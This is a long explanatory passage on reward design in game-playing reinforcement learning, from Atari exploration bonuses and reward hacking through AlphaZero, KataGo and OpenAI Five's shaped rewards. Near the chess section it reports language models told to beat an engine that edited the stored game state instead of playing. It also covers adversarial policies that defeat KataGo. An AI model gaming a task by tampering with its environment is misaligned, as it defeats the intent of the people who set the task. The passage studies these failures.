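One remedy for sparse rewards is to start training episodes closer to the reward. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started episodes from positions saved during human play. Their agent did much better than earlier learners in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which both have sparse rewards, but people had already done the exploring for it.

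Other researchers paid the agent to explore. The simplest *exploration bonus* depends on how often the agent has visited a situation:

reward = game reward + β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Exact counts are of little use on a video screen, where hardly any image repeats, so Bellemare and colleagues estimated them in 2016 with a model of how familiar an image was. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent reached 15 rooms, while the same learner without the bonus reached two.

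In 2018 Burda and colleagues at OpenAI measured novelty by prediction error. They trained one network to predict the output of another whose weights were random and fixed. Its predictions were poor for unfamiliar images, so the agent received a larger bonus for larger errors. The agent scored above the average human in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations, and it occasionally finished the first level. Its behavior also showed that a novelty bonus is itself a proxy objective. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to reach, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Agents seldom survive long near such dangers, so those situations stay unfamiliar and continue to earn a bonus.

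Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber's research laboratory published in 2019, relied more on memory. Its first stage worked in a loop:

1. Choose a promising situation from an archive.
2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Save any new kind of situation, or a better route to an old one.

The algorithm treated two situations as the same if their screens matched when reduced to a tiny, coarse image. A second stage trained a neural network to imitate the best routes under random disturbances, so that the final policy did not depend on replaying exact button presses. The final policy averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With hand-coded information about rooms, keys and the player's position, the average exceeded 650,000, and the best run reached nearly 18 million, above the human record of 1.2 million at the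 time. However, the emulator let the agent return to any saved state any number of times during training, which human players cannot do.

### All 57 games, and the human records

DeepMind (2020) introduced Agent57 and claimed that earlier deep-learning agents had consistently failed to score in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. This is too strong for Montezuma's Revenge, where the exploration methods had already scored. But no single agent had done well across the standard set of 57 games, including these four.

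Agent57 trained a family of policies that differed in the size of their exploration bonus and in their discount factor, γ. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits Agent57's success to a meta-controller, which chose the policy to use in each game. Policies with large bonuses suited Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Skiing needed a discount factor close to 1, because the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.00005 of its size, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. With γ = 0.9999, the highest value Agent57 used, the same penalty counts for 90 per cent of its size.

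Agent57 passed the average-human baseline in every game, but it needed tens of billions of frames to do so in the game that took longest. In many games it still scored far below the human world record, which Toromanoff and colleagues had proposed as the standard of comparison a year earlier.

Later work reduced both gaps. In 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind passed the average-human baseline in all 57 games after 390 million frames of each, or about 1,800 hours of play. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues reached roughly human-level scores on a set of 26 easier games after two hours of play in each, about as long as the human testers had practised. The same year, Fan and colleagues reported scores above the human world record in 24 of the 57 games. DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, also did very well on Atari. None of these results shows an agent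 beating the human record in every game.

### A circling boat and a blinking pyramid

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most players assume the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained with this score as its reward. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

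The problem was the score, since the game ran as its makers intended and the boat broke no rule. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the agent had found a loop that gave it a net gain in reward. Rewarding the agent for net progress along the course, instead of for hitting targets, would remove that gain.

The other well-known case comes from Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour while avoiding enemies. In 2018 Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks on Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the versions with the highest scores. One network completed the first level of Q*bert and then hopped about seemingly at random. The cubes began to blink, the game didn't go on to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

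The points came from a bug in the game, since no rule of Q*bert gives points for hopping around a finished level. A million points would be over 5,000 per cent of the 2013 expert's baseline, so a table of normalised scores would have shown a spectacular result without showing how the program got it. In 22 of 30 test runs, the same network failed to trigger the bug and scored poorly.

Another network from the same experiments learned a loop that the rules allowed. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life. The agent could repeat this with no net loss of lives, so it could keep scoring without finishing the level. The fault this time lay in the scoring, as in CoastRunners. A designer who wanted levels completed could reward completion directly or stop rewarding such kills, without fixing the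 software.

Mnih and colleagues note that an earlier evolutionary method, trained repeatedly on identical runs of the emulator, had already exploited design flaws in several Atari games. They gave DQN a 5 per cent chance of acting at random during tests, which serves much the same purpose as sticky actions.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

If the score is a poor guide to good play, people can judge the play instead, but a person could not rate millions of moves. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore trained a second neural network to predict people's judgements. This *reward model* supplied the reward, and the agent never saw the game's score.

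The method alternates between collecting judgements and training. A person watches two clips of the agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The reward model assigns a number to every step, and the sum over a clip is its score. If the clips have scores of A and B, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with clips in place of players. If A is 2 and B is 1, P is about 0.73. Training minimises a loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice produces a larger correction. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current rewards and produces new clips for people to compare.

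With about 5,500 human comparisons of short clips per game, agents made substantial progress in most of the seven Atari games that DQN had first played. They mostly scored lower than agents trained on the true score, and in Q*bert the agent could not get past the first level, which Christiano and colleagues suspected was because short clips of that game were hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human judgements worked better than training on the score. The score rewards a driver for overtaking, which random steering seldom achieves. People also preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another, so their choices acted as a shaping reward that nobody had to write down. The same method used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a goal that would be difficult to express as a formula.

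In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games from both comparisons and a human player's demonstrations. The agents did better than pure imitation in seven games and beat the human baseline in two, without using the score.

A reward model is fitted to the play that people have seen, and its predictions can be badly wrong on other play. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons early instead of throughout training. In Pong, the resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same moves in endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them. In Hero, an agent repeatedly shot at a spider and narrowly missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, another kept moving towards the key without picking it up. The predicted reward rose while the game score stayed low.

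In these cases the fault was in the learned reward, not in the game's score or the game itself, so agents had a third thing to exploit. Collecting more human comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes partly fixes this, because a person who sees the spider survive will rate the clip lower. But the people comparing clips must be able to recognise the failure, and they have to keep comparing clips for as long as training continues.

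### Unfamiliar games

Researchers tested all these agents on games the agents had already practised. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead describes a set of small puzzle games that test how an agent copes with a game it has never seen. The games are turn-based and use a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to work out the rules and what completes a level. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the player lacks early feedback, but here it also cannot practise for a million games first.

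The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two independently completed every level on their first attempt. So some people can solve each game without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, gives the official rule for a completed level as

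level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero.

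Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level and an agent completes only the first three:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
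| 4 and 5 | 9 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The game score is 4.95 / 15, or 33 per cent. A separate cap, 40 per cent in this case, stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels with speed on the others. The overall score is the average of the game scores. An agent could finish every level and still score 62.7 per cent because it wasted actions, so that result does not mean it solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

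Reinforcement learning did comparatively well at first. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest learned during play which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. When the foundation released the full benchmark in March 2026, the best large language models scored below 1 per cent on the main private test.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores for OpenAI's newest language model. The result depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long histories. Astra's scores varied with both the harness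 and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping track of what it had already worked out seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard harness scores, 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

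At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn simple, unfamiliar games from very little experience, which DQN and its successors do very poorly. But the baseline is again modest. It is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles.

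The score counts only actions sent to the game, so it also ignores how much computing a model does between moves. Astra's 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098, or about $475 a game if it played each of the 55 games in the semi-private test set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

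## Go and chess from 2016 on: rewarding only the result

Go and chess have a result on which both players agree, whereas an Atari score is only a proxy for good play. DeepMind rewarded its board-game programs for that result: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, where the game allows it, 0 for a draw. They earned nothing for captured pieces or territory. The programs became stronger than any person, but the reward did not specify what kind of win the designers wanted, and the best Go programs still lost to some opponents that human beginners could beat.

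### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player's score is the number of grid points they occupy or surround, and the player who moves second gets a bonus, usually 7.5 points. *Learning to Play* explains that programs had to learn an evaluation function for Go because nobody had managed to write a good one by hand.

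AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from a database of human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started from random play. DeepMind reported that after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version from early 2017, by 89 games to 11.

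AlphaZero applied a simplified version of the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability p, and a value v, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 to 1. These outputs are not useful at first, and a search partly compensates for their errors.

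### How the search teaches the network

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the running average for every move on the line.

The search has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses much the same method, picks the move with the highest value of

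V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

according to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. V is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position.

Suppose there are two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, but the simulations consistently average a value of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. After 16 simulations, A has had 7 and B has had 9. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.59, so the next simulation goes to B. After 100 simulations, A has had 20 and B has had 80. The search favors B despite the network's higher probability for A, because looking ahead showed that B leads to better positions.

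AlphaZero then trains the network to agree with the search. It records the share of simulations that each move received, written π, and after the game it also knows the result z. For each position, it adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If v is 0.3, the term is 0.49 after a win and 1.69 after a loss. The second term adds up −π × ln p over all the moves and measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. In the example it is 1.33, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network gave A 0.2 and B 0.8. The third term adds a small penalty for large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

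The next search in a similar position starts by favouring B, so it can use its simulations to look for an even better move. Training on that search improves the network again, and the cycle repeats. Samuel's checkers program also corrected quick judgements with deeper ones, but it could settle on evaluations that were consistent and worthless. AlphaZero avoids this because the value estimates that guide its search are trained to match the results of finished games. The reward affects the policy only through these estimates, because the policy itself is trained to match the search.

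AlphaZero uses a simpler training target than TD-Gammon. It moves its estimate for every position straight towards the game's final result, whereas TD-Gammon moved each estimate towards the next one. Chance results in single games averaged out over the 44 million games of chess AlphaZero played in training.

Tesauro had expected that games without dice would need an artificial source of randomness. AlphaZero adds randomness in two ways. It mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and during training it picks moves in proportion to the number of simulations each received, instead of always playing the one with the most.

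### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, to generate the self-play games. By DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the world-champion shogi program, in less than two. The finished versions then played 100-game matches at one minute a move. The last column shows each score as a rating gap, calculated with the Elo formula.

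| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | about 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | about 70 |

None of the opponents was human, but chess programs had been well ahead of people for years, so beating Stockfish implies superhuman chess. AlphaZero played White in 25 of the 28 wins. It also beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings, so its success did not depend on a few favourite lines.

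AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network was much better at selecting which moves to examine. Silver and colleagues suggest that the type of search mattered too. Stockfish's search assumes best play by both sides, so a single badly misjudged position can determine the score of a whole line. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, so its network's errors tend to cancel out.

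Critics of the chess match, including Stockfish's co-author Tord Romstad, objected to its conditions. Stockfish normally varies how long it spends on each move, but the match fixed the time at one minute. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. At 70 million positions a second, it searched 4.2 billion in a minute, about four for every byte of memory, so it must have discarded most of its analysis. The version of Stockfish was a year old, and the two programs ran on such different hardware that no exact comparison was possible.

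DeepMind answered most of these objections with a rematch of 1,000 games, published in *Science* in 2018. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a rating gap of about 50 points, half the gap in the first match, so the critics were right that the original conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead.

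It was also short-lived. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2021 that their program had gained about 80 points a year over the previous five years.

### What the best chess programs learn from now

Part of that later progress came from AlphaZero's method. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that trains a network through self-play, as AlphaZero did, and publishes the data. The project's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun to use a network trained on this data. Stockfish's network is small and fast, so the program could keep its rapid search while evaluating positions better than a handwritten formula could. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether.

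Stockfish 18, released in 2026, learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, later the same year, its developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. They measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

Stockfish's network therefore learns by supervised learning, but the evaluations it imitates come from Leela, which learned from wins, draws and losses. Stockfish is now the stronger player. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Leela in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs, with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. In the 2026 final, it beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41.

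### MuZero learns the game's dynamics

AlphaZero was given the rules, and its search used them to work out which position would follow from each move and whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that has to learn how to work these things out as well.

MuZero's network has three components. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward. The third takes an internal state and, like AlphaZero's network, gives a policy and a value. The search runs entirely on internal states, so the program can look ahead without running the game.

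To train it, the researchers take a stretch of a recorded game and feed in the actions the program took over the next five steps. The loss adds up three errors at each step: between the predicted and actual reward, between the predicted value and the later return, and between the policy and the search's choices. In board games, the only reward is the final 1, 0 or −1. The internal state only has to contain what the program needs for these three predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

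MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network for each evaluation. When its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to ten seconds, allowing far longer searches than those it had trained with, it still kept up with a version of the search that used the true rules.

Because the same program did not need to be given the rules, it could also learn Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout play. Its median human-normalised score over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, after 20 billion frames of play per game. Looking ahead helped less in Atari than in Go, with performance levelling off at about 100 simulations a move, perhaps because the learned model is less accurate for video games.

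MuZero did not learn without rules in every sense. The real game still decided what happened after each move and who had won.

### What a win leaves out

Rewarding only the result still involves several design decisions, including how much a draw is worth. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, counting a draw as 0 gives a certain draw the same expected reward as a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. But in the last round of a tournament, a chess player who needs a win would take the gamble, while one who needs only a draw would not.

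The reward is also the same however long a win takes. AlphaZero uses no discount factor in board games, so, like Samuel's memorising program, it gains nothing by winning sooner. In chess, 50 moves without progress make a draw, which limits the delay, and AlphaZero's input includes a count of those moves.

In Go, rewarding only the result leaves out the margin of victory. A win by half a point and a win by 50 points both earn 1. A program that is well ahead will win after almost any sensible move, so the reward doesn't favor the move that keeps the most points. The program may even give points away to remove a small remaining risk of losing. These "slack" moves are correct if the aim is to win, but a student can't rely on them to learn which endgame move keeps the most points.

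A program with a large handicap has a similar problem at the start of the game. If every move almost certainly loses, all the moves have nearly the same expected reward, and the program has little basis for choosing between them.

Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps, so he added a term for the score. If x is the final margin, positive for a win, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

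u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first part is the usual 1 or −1. In the second, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent rises steeply near the predicted margin and flattens far from it, so KataGo gains something from a few extra points but little more from an enormous win.

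The table compares three possible moves in an example position on a full-sized board, with c set to 0.4. KataGo predicts that it will win by 20.5 points from this position.

| Move | Outcome | Reward for winning only | With the score term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Wins by 20.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Slack | Wins by 14.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Greedy | 96%: wins by 30.5; 4%: loses by 9.5 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

The score term does what Wu intended, since the slack move is now penalized, but it also makes the greedy move the best of the three. By KataGo's formula, ten more points outweigh a risk of up to about 5 per cent of losing the game. The term is not a potential-based shaping reward, and it changes which policy is best, as intended. A program used for teaching has a slightly different goal from one built to win matches, and a designer who wants both has to decide how many extra points justify a small risk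 of losing.

KataGo also predicts the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board, but these predictions are extra training targets, not rewards. They help with credit assignment because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, while a wrong prediction about who would own the lower left corner does. Without these targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. With these and other improvements, it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

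### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Training on the result does not guarantee good play against every opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries learned much as KataGo had, but they played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against themselves, and they learned only from their own moves. Their search used the frozen copy's network to predict its replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. They started the adversaries against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversaries improved.

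The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It took one corner and scattered stones that could not survive across the rest of the board. KataGo passed when it appeared to be far ahead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer Go rules that KataGo used, an area counts as territory only if it contains no enemy stones, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's points. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting.

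Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another against the protected version, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing all of its stones at once.

More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the unprotected version at 4,096 simulations a move, a level the researchers consider well beyond the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware.

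The adversary beats KataGo but is not a strong player, since it loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they always make the higher-rated player the favourite. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents measures KataGo's typical strength but does not show how badly it can play.

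Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. The ring also worked against other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness was not limited to one training run.

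### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations a move, again using rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might evaluate the safety of groups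 with a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have that problem. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained a fresh attack on each. In every case below, the defending program had 65,536 simulations a move.

| Defence | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
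| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attacks used rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. Those differences matter little to a human defender. Another adversary used a new tactic against a KataGo network from the end of 2023. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations a move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

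The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against any known attack took little computation. Finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually produce a secure program. With the network type ruled out, they suspect that the narrow range of opponents in self-play causes the vulnerability.

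### Which kind of failure this is

KataGo's losses come from situations that its training did not cover. The reward was not at fault, since it scored such games as −1 and so favored avoiding them. The small score term does not explain the losses either, because KataGo loses many points as well as the game when its ring is captured. The adversary did not exploit a software bug, since it only placed stones and passed, as any player does.

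KataGo was playing to win but misjudged the position, so its losses were also not cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. For most of a lost game, it put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. The experiments also show that the usual remedy, more varied training, can be demanding. Extra examples of rings protected KataGo against the rings it had seen, but it did not learn the general idea that a beginner picks up from a short explanation.

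The early passing trick is a less clear case. KataGo misjudged the consequences of passing, which is again a failure of training, but it lost partly because the software enforced a scoring rule that few human players would apply that way.

### Winning when the rules are not enforced

All these programs could affect the result only by making moves. AlphaZero's software sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, detects when the game has ended, and assigns the reward. A program restricted in this way cannot move a rook diagonally or edit the score, so its designers did not have to write a reward that ruled out cheating.

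Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some language models that could run commands on a computer, when told to win against a chess engine, altered the stored state of the game instead of outplaying the engine. This differs from AlphaZero's training because the models were following an instruction, not collecting a reward for each game. But the instruction to win, like a reward based only on the result, did not specify that the models had to follow the rules. A human player would take that for granted, but a program that can change the game record may be able to meet the same test for a win by editing the file.

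This failure comes from a flaw in the game, like the bug in Q*bert. The direct fix is to keep the position and the referee where the player cannot access them. A designer could instead penalise tampering, but would have to detect every form of it. The reward of 1 for a win worked so well in Go and chess because the software around the learner enforced everything else people mean by winning.

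## Team and strategy video games from 2018 on: shaped and sparse rewards at scale

A chess program that learns only from the result gets its reward after about 80 moves. In Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, a program makes about 20,000 decisions before the game ends. Players also act simultaneously, see only part of the map and have to cooperate. Rewarding only the result, as AlphaZero's designers had done, therefore looked unpromising. Most researchers also used hand-designed rewards, recorded human games or rewards that evolved during training. In 2026 a program for a smaller strategy game reached superhuman strength without any of these.

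### The reward table in Dota 2

Each team in Dota 2 defends a base in one corner of the map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero, who earns gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and *creeps*. Creeps are weak units that march between the bases along three paths called lanes. Gold buys equipment, and experience makes the hero stronger.

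Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the program that OpenAI trained to play this game. It learned by self-play, with 80 per cent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. The researchers wanted it to beat professionals, but they rewarded it for much more than winning. They drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. These are the main entries:

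| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient, as a fraction of its health | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Change in own health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | That hero |
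| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Striking the blow that kills a creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

A kill still earns a net reward despite the penalty, because the gold and experience it brings are worth more. OpenAI added the small penalty to keep the total reward for a kill from growing too large.

Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply. A hero loses reward when its health drops and regains it by healing, much as with a potential. The guarantee fails because of rewards like the one for gold, which a hero earns when it gains gold and keeps after spending or losing that gold. A team that was ahead could therefore collect more reward by delaying its win, although discounting limits the gain.

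### One player's reward for a kill

OpenAI then adjusted these raw rewards. Since one team's gain is the other's loss, the program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. It also shrank rewards as the game went on, because strong heroes late in a game can kill many creeps at once, and training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. Finally, it shared rewards within the team according to a number between 0 and 1 called *team spirit*, written τ. Together, these rules give

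r = 0.6^(T/10) × [(1 − τ)ρ + τA − E]

where ρ is the hero's raw reward, A is its team's average, E is the enemy team's average and T is the time in minutes. The reward for winning does not shrink with time.

Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 400 points of experience, and ignore any health lost in the fight. The killer's raw reward is 300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2.0. Its four teammates get nothing, so A is 0.4. The victim's raw reward is −1, so E is −0.2. With τ = 0.3, the killer's reward at the start of the game is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.72. Twenty minutes in, the factor 0.6² reduces it to 0.62. The table shows how team spirit divides the reward at the start of the game:

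| Team spirit τ | Killer | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The team's total is 3.0 in every row, and the enemy team's total is −3.0. With τ = 1, a hero on the far side of the map earns as much as the killer, which suits a team game but makes it hard to learn which hero's actions mattered. OpenAI therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small experiments, agents trained without sharing improved fastest at first, but those trained with τ = 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them.

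### OpenAI Five against human teams

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Two games are weak evidence, but the program won all 12 games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list from October 2018 on, including these two. It had lost both of its games at the sport's main tournament in August 2018.

OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it 42 times between them. The human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, some of them right after the teams had picked their heroes. Excluding all abandoned games, it won 99.0 per cent.

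These results apply to a restricted version of Dota 2. The program supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the human teams had to pick from this pool, on which the program had trained for months. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written rules determined which equipment the program bought and which abilities it improved. The program's estimated chance of winning the first game against OG was 52.8 per cent beforehand and 65.1 per cent after the humans' first pick.

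The program also received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers at every step, whereas people must click around the map to find much of the same information. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in simple laboratory tests and think players probably react more slowly during a game.

### When the shaped reward and winning differed

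The shaping sometimes worked against the intended goal. At one stage all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment showed that this had made little difference, so the heroes would probably have stopped grouping together anyway.

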